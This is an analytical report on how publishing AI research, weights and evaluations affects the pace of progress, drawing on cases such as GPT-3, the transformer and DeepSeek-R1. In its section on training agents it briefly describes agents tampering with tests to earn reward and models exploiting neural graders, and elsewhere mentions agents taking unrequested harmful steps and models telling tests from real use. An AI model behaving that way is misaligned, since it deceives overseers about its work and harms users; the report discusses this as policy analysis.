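Cottier's estimate started from how early GPT-3 appeared. If the earlier trend in training compute had continued, a model of its size would have appeared 25 months later. The largest models are usually well above the trend, and allowing for this reduced the gap to two months. A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs toward large language models about a year early. Cottier weighted these figures at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives 11 months, then lowered the result to six because interest in large language models had already been growing at the top labs. DeepMind, for example, had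 started scaling up its models before GPT-3, although one of its researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

The six-month estimate is an informed judgement, and it depends a good deal on how surprising it was that OpenAI spent so much on one model. Cottier could not separate the effect of the paper from that of inside knowledge and public excitement. If OpenAI had withheld the paper but still sold access to GPT-3, other labs would probably have been delayed by less than six months.

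Cottier also estimated the effects of several smaller decisions about what to release.

| What the developer released or withheld | Who it affected | Estimated effect (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, published | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | Saved 8% of compute (1% to 20%) |
| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | Two months' delay (one to six months) |
| Training code, withheld | Meta | Two weeks' delay (one to six weeks) |
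| Datasets and the code to prepare them, withheld | EleutherAI | Four weeks' delay (one to ten weeks) |

The delays given for EleutherAI are for GPT-NeoX-20B, the smaller model it managed to finish. Secrecy about code delayed EleutherAI, a group of outsiders, about four times as long as it delayed Meta, a large company with more money and more experienced engineers.

Other developers soon released substitutes for some of what OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI never released its training software for GPT-3, but the chip company NVIDIA released Megatron-LM, a program for training very large transformers, and Meta, EleutherAI and others built on it. EleutherAI collected a large public dataset, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Cottier calls this process a *diffusion cascade*, in which tools, datasets and smaller models spread first, and each makes it easier to rebuild the large model that its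 developer kept closed. One lab's secrecy is less effective when other organisations keep publishing these components.

The cascade mainly helped labs that were catching up. Cottier doubts that anything published about GPT-3, apart from the news of how well it worked, made a significant difference to Google or DeepMind, because they could already do the rest themselves.

Labs can also delay publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays slowed other developers significantly but did not calculate by how much. As a rough guide, if another lab would have made the same discovery independently six months after the GPT-3 paper's actual release, publishing four months sooner could have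 saved that lab up to ten months.

DeepMind's delay also shows that publication dates can be misleading evidence of a lab's progress. DeepMind had Gopher for about a year before announcing it, so someone counting published models in mid-2021 would have concluded that DeepMind was still well behind OpenAI.

### What if Google had kept the transformer secret?

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation the transformer saved, not how much time its publication saved. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, if nobody had ever found the transformer or anything as good, developers using LSTMs would have needed about four more years to match an early transformer trained on the 2023 budget (ln 352 / ln 4.1 ≈ 4.2). This is an upper limit on the time publication saved, because even if the transformer had been kept secret, Google could have used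 it, its employees could have taken the idea elsewhere, and other researchers could have found it themselves.

There is some reason to think other researchers would have found the transformer fairly soon anyway. Researchers had already been using attention for some time, and the new step was to build the whole network around it.

However, many experts did not see the transformer's value even after reading about it. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers. Thomas McCoy, a linguist now at Yale, recalled a team that considered working on transformers in the summer of 2017 and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, thought the design was conceptually wrong for language and did not expect it to do so well with a lot of data. Researchers who dismissed the published idea were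 probably not close to inventing it themselves. Most of those interviewed were academics, though, and an engineer at a large company was more likely to find it because its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

Google also underestimated the transformer. Its inventors wrote up their results without realising how important they were, according to The Japan Times (2023). Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that the company "underinvested" after the paper came out and was too scared to offer the public a chatbot that might say dumb things, while OpenAI "ran with it" (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*).

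Publication therefore probably advanced the frontier as well as helping followers. If Google had kept the transformer secret and invested just as little in it, OpenAI, the company most willing to build very large language models, would not have had the design. Google later learned from what OpenAI did. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, whether Google should have kept it secret, Shazeer replied that Google probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, and that this often showed in what other companies were doing. His answer is close to Bessen and Maskin's argument that an inventor can gain from imitators' improvements.

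Without publication, the delay could plausibly have been anywhere from several months to a few years. Cottier's figure of six months is for a later step, when several labs already knew about transformers and could afford to train large ones. Few people were looking for this design in 2017, so rediscovering it may have taken longer.

The Chinchilla rule probably saved less time. Its threefold saving for a model like GPT-3 equals the gain in the earlier worked example, which moved a rival forward by at most 5.7 months. Any large lab could also have found the mistake by testing different combinations of model size and amount of training text, although the tests would have been expensive.

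The Chinchilla rule also corrected another published result. Cottier notes that models like GPT-3 had roughly followed Kaplan's rule, so OpenAI's paper probably led some developers to waste computation on models that were too large. Developers also learned from that paper that scaling up would reliably work, a benefit that far outweighed the wasted computation. But part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to the Chinchilla rule came from undoing an error that publication had helped spread.

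### Published breakthroughs can narrow research

A published success could slow later progress if it draws too many researchers to the same idea. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 (*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*).

Lu and colleagues picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers' attention was spread across them. The coefficient is zero if every keyword appears equally often and approaches one if a few keywords dominate. It stayed flat until 2017, the year of the transformer paper, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. The team also sorted researchers each year into AI, computer systems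 or theory, and found that 54% of the roughly 919,000 moves between these areas were into AI.

Lu and colleagues tracked new ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They counted a noun once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and considered it dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and again after the transformer, but each time it then declined. The number of ideas in use rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough but later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Large language models may be following the same pattern, but Lu and colleagues say there are too few years of data to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two major advances.

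So the breakthroughs seem to have produced a burst of new ideas before research narrowed, but counting nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. A field can settle on standard terms without running out of ideas, and since 2022 many researchers have used language models to help write abstracts, which could also change the vocabulary. The data cover only published papers, so they would miss unusual work that companies keep private.

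It is also unclear how much of the narrowing came from publication, because jobs and investment drew people towards AI as well. An impressive closed product can apparently narrow a field at least as much as an open paper. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine remembered many colleagues abandoning their projects in 2018, after Google openly released BERT, a language model based on the transformer. But they described an even larger upheaval after OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a product in 2022. McCoy said that ChatGPT eliminated "entire types of research".

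If the narrowing is real, it could substantially slow or speed up AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains came from rare changes in design, and Lu and colleagues think the next breakthrough will have to draw on ideas outside the current approach. A field concentrated on the transformer may take longer to find a replacement, especially if the replacement shows its advantage only in large training runs. But it may also improve the transformer faster than a more varied field would. Lu and colleagues did not measure how well AI systems performed, so their data cannot show which effect is larger.

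## What happened to the pace of AI once leading labs published less?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long report on the model's test scores and risks but left out the model's size and its training data, method and computation, citing competition and safety. It had disclosed most of these details for GPT-3 three years earlier. Other leading labs also became more secretive, yet AI has since advanced at least as fast as before, and by most measures faster.

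### How much less labs publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers it considered strategic for six months. A DeepMind researcher told the newspaper it was hard to imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. The six-month delay equals Cottier's central estimate of how much time OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling saved other labs. If rivals would find a method by themselves in six months, publishing it after six months saves them almost no time.

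In *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint from July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, and colleagues examined 317 AI startups valued at a billion dollars or more. Over half had no paper that met the study's criteria. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies put much of their research. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not startups. Many of the 317 probably build products on other companies' models and never had much research to publish. The study is therefore better evidence that these companies contribute little to the scientific literature than that they used to contribute more.

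Labs have become more secretive about methods than about results. Late in 2026, two of them disclosed more about their progress, though not in a way that would help anyone train a better model. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki hoped that labs would agree on safety limits based on such measurements, and thought this mattered more than hiding OpenAI's position from competitors. The blogger Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

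### How fast AI has advanced since

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's post, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a loss of L represents the same average uncertainty as a choice among e^L equally likely tokens, which would be about 2.7 tokens for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the mathematics model.

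*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

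Scaling curves suggest the opposite, that steady growth in computation should make loss fall more and more slowly. With the transformer exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 19% of the loss that a better model could still avoid (1 − 10^(−0.093)). As the avoidable loss shrinks, each 19% cut is a smaller amount.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from the later stages of training.

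Broader measures of capability also show AI speeding up, but at other times and by smaller amounts. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures, including the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of those scores.

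| Measure | New pace compared with the old | When the pace changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score of any developer | 1.9 times | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | 1.4 times | October 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 | No change | – |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, its own models | 1.9 times | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times | February 2026 |

WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that the benchmark shows no speed-up because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

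The ECI also shows no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll summarises a tentative explanation from METR researchers. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and this skill raises benchmark scores even when the underlying model has barely changed. OpenAI may have relied more on this skill in some years and on better pretraining in others. If so, the index could rise steadily while loss fell in a burst.

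### Why the faster pace does not settle the question

All the speed-ups in the table came after GPT-4, so greater secrecy did not stop AI from accelerating. AI might have accelerated more if labs had kept publishing. We can't rule this out, because several other factors were also driving progress at the time.

Progress continued partly because labs kept using more computation. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that the computation in the largest training runs was growing about 3.5-fold a year, because spending grew 2.6-fold and each dollar bought 1.35 times as much. That is a 43-fold increase over three years, so even a lab that learned nothing from its rivals would have built much better models. Steady growth in computation doesn't explain why progress sped up, though. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that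 METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the speedup at Anthropic.

OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026 may partly be delayed progress. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, METR's slow rate understates the pace of the underlying research and its fast rate overstates it. If OpenAI's loss had fallen steadily from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026, it would have dropped by about 0.04 a year, only twice METR's slow rate.

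Secrecy might even have prolonged OpenAI's stall. Techkoll reports that the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling before 2026, while that of OpenAI's models was relatively flat. If Anthropic's researchers knew how to avoid the problem that was holding OpenAI back, publishing the method could have shortened the delay. No public evidence shows that they did, and the two companies tested their models on different data, so this is only a possibility.

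AI also now does part of the research. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

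In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much help Anthropic's researchers would need to double the company's pace. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of two rates, c for computation and a for methods. To double c + a without faster growth in computation, methods must improve at a rate of

2(c + a) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times the old rate. If the two rates were equal to begin with, methods must improve three times as fast, and if computation was growing half as fast as methods, 2.5 times.

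Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter equally, so progress on methods depends on the square root of their product. With a fixed amount of computation, making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Thomas Kwa makes a more cautious argument in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and from this Kwa concludes that coding agents plausibly make its researchers more than twice as productive.

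If AI speeds up research this much everywhere, published papers save rivals less time. If a rival would once have needed 12 months to find a method, and AI now lets it work three times as fast, it would need four months, so publication could save it at most four. A lab without good research agents would still need 12 months, so it would gain more from the paper.

Some doubt that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the ECI's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have reached Anthropic a year later. METR partly agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it believes AI accounts for most of the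 pace now. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater research effort.

Labs are also still benefiting from ideas they published before they became secretive. Reasoning models build on chain-of-thought prompting, a method Google researchers published in 2022 in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also keeps growing with the size of training runs. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, if computation grows 3.5-fold a year, that advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year without any new ideas. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of their work, suggests that growing computation may largely drive what looks like a stream of new methods. If that is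 right, the slowdown from publishing less would appear only after several years, when labs needed a replacement for the transformer and the lab that had one did not publish it.

### What a fair comparison would need

The ideal test would compare how long published methods and equally valuable secret ones took to reach other labs. Researchers could come close to this by taking papers that DeepMind finished shortly before its embargo began and similar ones from shortly after, and comparing when rivals started using the methods. But only DeepMind knows which papers it held back, and only the rivals know when they started using a method. Model release dates are a poor substitute for those starting dates, because labs can announce a model long after training it, as DeepMind did with Gopher a year later.

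The comparison would also have to account for each lab's computation and its use of AI in research, and measure leaders and followers separately.

Even with good data, the effect on the frontier could be too small to detect. In the earlier worked example, new researchers drawn in by publication raised the growth of effective compute from tenfold to twelvefold a year, which makes progress 8% faster on a logarithmic scale. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of software progress could change nearly tenfold under different assumptions. An 8% slowdown from secrecy would be smaller than that uncertainty, but over ten years it would still set the frontier back by most of a year's progress.

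### Have followers fallen further behind?

Secrecy could have a larger effect on labs trying to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, and in May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months. Its estimate for October 2026 was six to seven months, but this covered only cybersecurity skills, so it is not comparable with the first two.

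The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. By these estimates, open-weight developers were three months behind the frontier in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, so they made six months of frontier progress in seven months. The estimates are too rough for a one-month increase in the lag to mean much, but if secrecy had cut followers off from the leaders' progress, the lag would probably have grown much more.

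The lag has been longer in tests on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a public test, sometimes without meaning to. A follower that wants attention for a new model also has good reason to concentrate on the best-known benchmarks.

All these figures are probably too small, because they compare release dates. Suppose a leading lab finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while an open-weight developer finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. The measured lag is three months, but the developer was six months behind. If the leading lab never releases its best model, that model isn't counted. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that, according to Mowshowitz, is well ahead of GPT-6.2.

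Followers also seem to be further behind in pretraining than these lags suggest. The AI company Magic describes a training recipe in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). With it, Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, using about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and clearly outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of loss. By Magic's scaling curves, training a model that good without the recipe would have cost more than $100 million. So leading open-weight developers lack methods that would save them more than 90% of their pretraining computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold saving equals a year of progress.

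Open-weight developers probably close some of this gap in the later stages of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress didn't require a better base model, and a follower can get much of that half by imitating a leader's model.

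### How methods spread without papers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. The developer never sees the other model's weights or learns how the other company trained it. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues showed that this can take little data and computing time. They trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%.

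Their model already knew a lot of mathematics from its pretraining, and the examples mostly taught it to reason at length before answering. Distillation can therefore quickly copy a skill that a base model nearly has, but it is a poor substitute for pretraining. A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning and blocking suspicious customers, but its remaining customers still see the model's answers and can train on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

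Distillation also makes it hard to tell how quickly followers discover methods for themselves. A follower that trains on a leader's answers can reach the same benchmark score with less computation and no better method. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, suggests that the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability might fall 60-fold a year, though some groups of models in its analysis gave 16- to 26-fold. A critic in the discussion found the lower range reasonable for the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score, but thought it overstated the improvement in methods.

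If these rates are accurate, a follower with a tenth of a leader's computation could match the leader's model after about ten months at 16-fold a year (ln 10 / ln 16 ≈ 0.83 years), or about seven months at 60-fold.

Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers often leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a failing training run. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve, was lead author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and then co-founded Anthropic with a group from OpenAI. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Nobody seems to have measured how much time these moves save a rival.

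A product can also show competitors what is worth attempting, as GPT-3 did. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the method secret but published charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Competitors learned that the approach worked and that putting more computation into it would improve results. OpenAI's loss data may have a similar effect. A lab that doubted that pretraining could still improve much now knows that a rival has made large gains there in under a year, and may put more computation into looking for them.

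Followers then publish what they work out. In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a paper explaining how to train one. But if nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning only late that year. Besides knowing the basic method, a lab evidently needs chips, tasks that a computer can grade, and practice running the method on a large scale.

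Useful methods also come from outside the large labs. The optimizer Muon, which adjusts a model's weights during training, came out of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Chinese developers later used it in much larger open-weight models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can also combine such published work with methods they don't share.

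## Which publications make dangerous autonomous systems more likely?

An optimizer like Muon helps anyone who trains a model, whatever the model is for. Other publications are more relevant to autonomy because they provide what someone needs to build an agent. Released weights provide a capable base model, training recipes explain how to train it on long tasks, agent software provides a scaffold to run it in, and published measurements of capability give builders some reason to think the effort will pay off. Research on safety and interpretability (how a network works inside) is meant to make the resulting agent easier to control, but builders can sometimes use it too.

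### DeepSeek-R1, a published training recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason with very few human examples. DeepSeek gave a base model questions whose answers a computer could check. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, and ran its code against tests. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for using the right format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

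Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times. If r(i) is the reward for answer i, the algorithm gives that answer the score

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

and adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Two further terms keep each update small and stop the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

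If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 81% chance of getting at least one of the 16 right (1 − 0.9¹⁶). With a 1% chance per attempt, this falls to 15%. So the method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

DeepSeek's base model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Nobody had trained it specifically to do that, though its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

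This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team started with a few thousand readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected good answers. One round of this training on selected answers used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods. DeepSeek released the weights of both models and of several smaller ones trained on R1's outputs.

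The January 2025 paper explained the algorithm and the rewards, but DeepSeek withheld the training questions, the code and most of the settings. A longer version, published in *Nature* that September, added settings such as the learning rate. Others had made the method work months earlier. Four days after the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that a model with 3 billion parameters had learned to check its own work on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computation. Eight weeks after the release, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters to score 50% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. The team's first attempt with GRPO had reached only 30%, so the missing details mattered, but they delayed a skilled team by eight weeks at most. The team then published its code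 and data.

DeepSeek's paper probably saved the leading labs very little time, because several groups evidently had the idea already. OpenAI had o1, and Google had released a reasoning model in December. Moonshot AI published a similar method in the same week as DeepSeek. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had described reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers two months earlier, and DeepSeek itself had published GRPO, the training algorithm the paper used, in early 2024. The paper was more useful to universities and smaller companies that had no such project under way.

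For developers building on DeepSeek's work, the model weights mattered at least as much as the method. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Anyone who downloaded the base model could avoid about 95% of the total cost.

### From mathematics problems to agents

R1 was a weak agent. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. But the same algorithm can train an agent. The developer replaces the mathematics question with a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and lets the model issue commands until it stops. A grader then runs the tests and gives the whole sequence of commands a reward of 1 or 0. Guo and colleagues thought it would be "not hard" to build a reinforcement learning environment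 for tool use.

Doing this at scale is harder. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken ten minutes to run and grade, one machine would have needed about a century to complete them. A developer needs thousands of machines working in parallel and a great many tasks. Guo and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computation. Their paper showed other developers how to use these but did not supply them. For autonomy, a large public collection of realistic tasks with automatic graders would probably matter more than another description of the algorithm.

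*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, links the faster growth of time horizons in 2024 and 2025 to this kind of reinforcement learning, which added capability using a fraction of the total training computation. The timing fits, but the leading labs developed their agent training privately. There is no good public evidence that the R1 paper contributed much to today's agents, although they share a principle with R1.

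Rewarding only the result also creates a safety problem. An agent that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as one that repairs the program, unless the grader detects the tampering. Guo and colleagues avoided neural-network graders for reasoning because models learn to exploit them. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, they used such graders for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A developer who copies the method with a less reliable grader may train an agent to cheat.

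### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing research leads to more misuse or less. A paper makes no difference to attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or got it from other attackers, or to those who cannot understand it or lack the money and skill to apply it. The attackers who gain most are those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the result but could not have found it themselves.

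As an invented example, suppose every frontier lab could use a new training method, but 90% would soon have found it anyway. Publication helps only the other 10%. If 60% of mid-sized developers could use the method and 10% would have found it anyway, publication helps 50%. If 2% of hobbyists could use it and none would have found it, publication helps 2%.

Who benefits most from a publication depends on what is released. A deep insight is most useful to people who could almost have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

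A publication helps defenders if it alerts them to a threat they had missed or helps them find a fix. The fix also has to reach everyone who needs it. Publishing software flaws can help defenders a lot, because a company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Publishing flaws in locks helps much less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

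Shevlane and Dafoe responded to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that the delay was futile. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

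They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, arguing that a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That question is compatible with measuring counterfactual acceleration. Moonshot and DeepSeek published their papers almost simultaneously, so neither paper sped up progress much by itself. But if both companies and the Allen Institute had not published, outsiders might have waited considerably longer.

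The framework is mainly about deliberate misuse, though Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that it also covers negligence. When an autonomous agent takes harmful steps nobody asked for, fixing the problem means changing the agent itself. Publication may help researchers find a fix, but the fix still has to reach the copies in use. A company that runs a closed model can replace it for all its customers at once. Nobody can do that for the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. Guo and colleagues also warned that further training could weaken the model's safety protections.

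### Published security fixes as a test

In computer security, the case for disclosing a flaw depends on the fix reaching users before attackers can exploit the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, found that this is no longer a safe assumption, because an open-weight model could work back from a published fix to the flaw and produce a working attack before users had received the update. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, writes that even a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for an AI agent to find it.

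AI has widened what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, the range of attackers who are skilled enough to use a publication but not skilled enough to discover its contents themselves. Less skilled attackers can now use a model to make up for the skill they lack, so software is a less favourable case for disclosure than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed in 2020.

Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, and their findings do not show that attackers are winning. Defenders use AI too. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That is more than three times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find such flaws by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had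 exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. That count covers only confirmed attacks in the first half of 2026, before the model that Ament and colleagues tested came out.

Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster, as Ament and colleagues recommend. AI developers can't do the same after a training recipe is published, because no update protects everyone from the agents that other people train with it. So Shevlane and Dafoe are still right to doubt the analogy, even though software has turned out to be less safe than they thought.

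### Should researchers publish what models can do?

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that publishing evaluations of AI agents reduces risk even if it attracts investment. He had a stake in the question because he helped start the evaluation team that later became METR. The post covers test results, the tasks themselves, and incidental details of how an agent works, but not methods for training better models.

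Christiano mainly argued that people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A company may protect its weights too weakly if it doesn't realise what a thief could do with them. It may also wrongly assume that its model cannot distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and unless there is a serious accident, that evidence comes mainly from measurements. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

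Part of that guess rests on an argument about timing. If investors neglect agents now, easy improvements pile up, and developers will make them all quickly once the money arrives. Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later. If a day of preparation later is worth v times as much as a day now, the net gain in present days is

0.5v − 1,

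which is positive only if v is more than 2. Christiano put v at about 2 for technical safety research, which is the break-even point, and higher for policy. The half-day is also very uncertain, since Christiano was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. At 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five times as much as a day now. The timing argument therefore makes the cost of acceleration smaller but does not clearly remove it.

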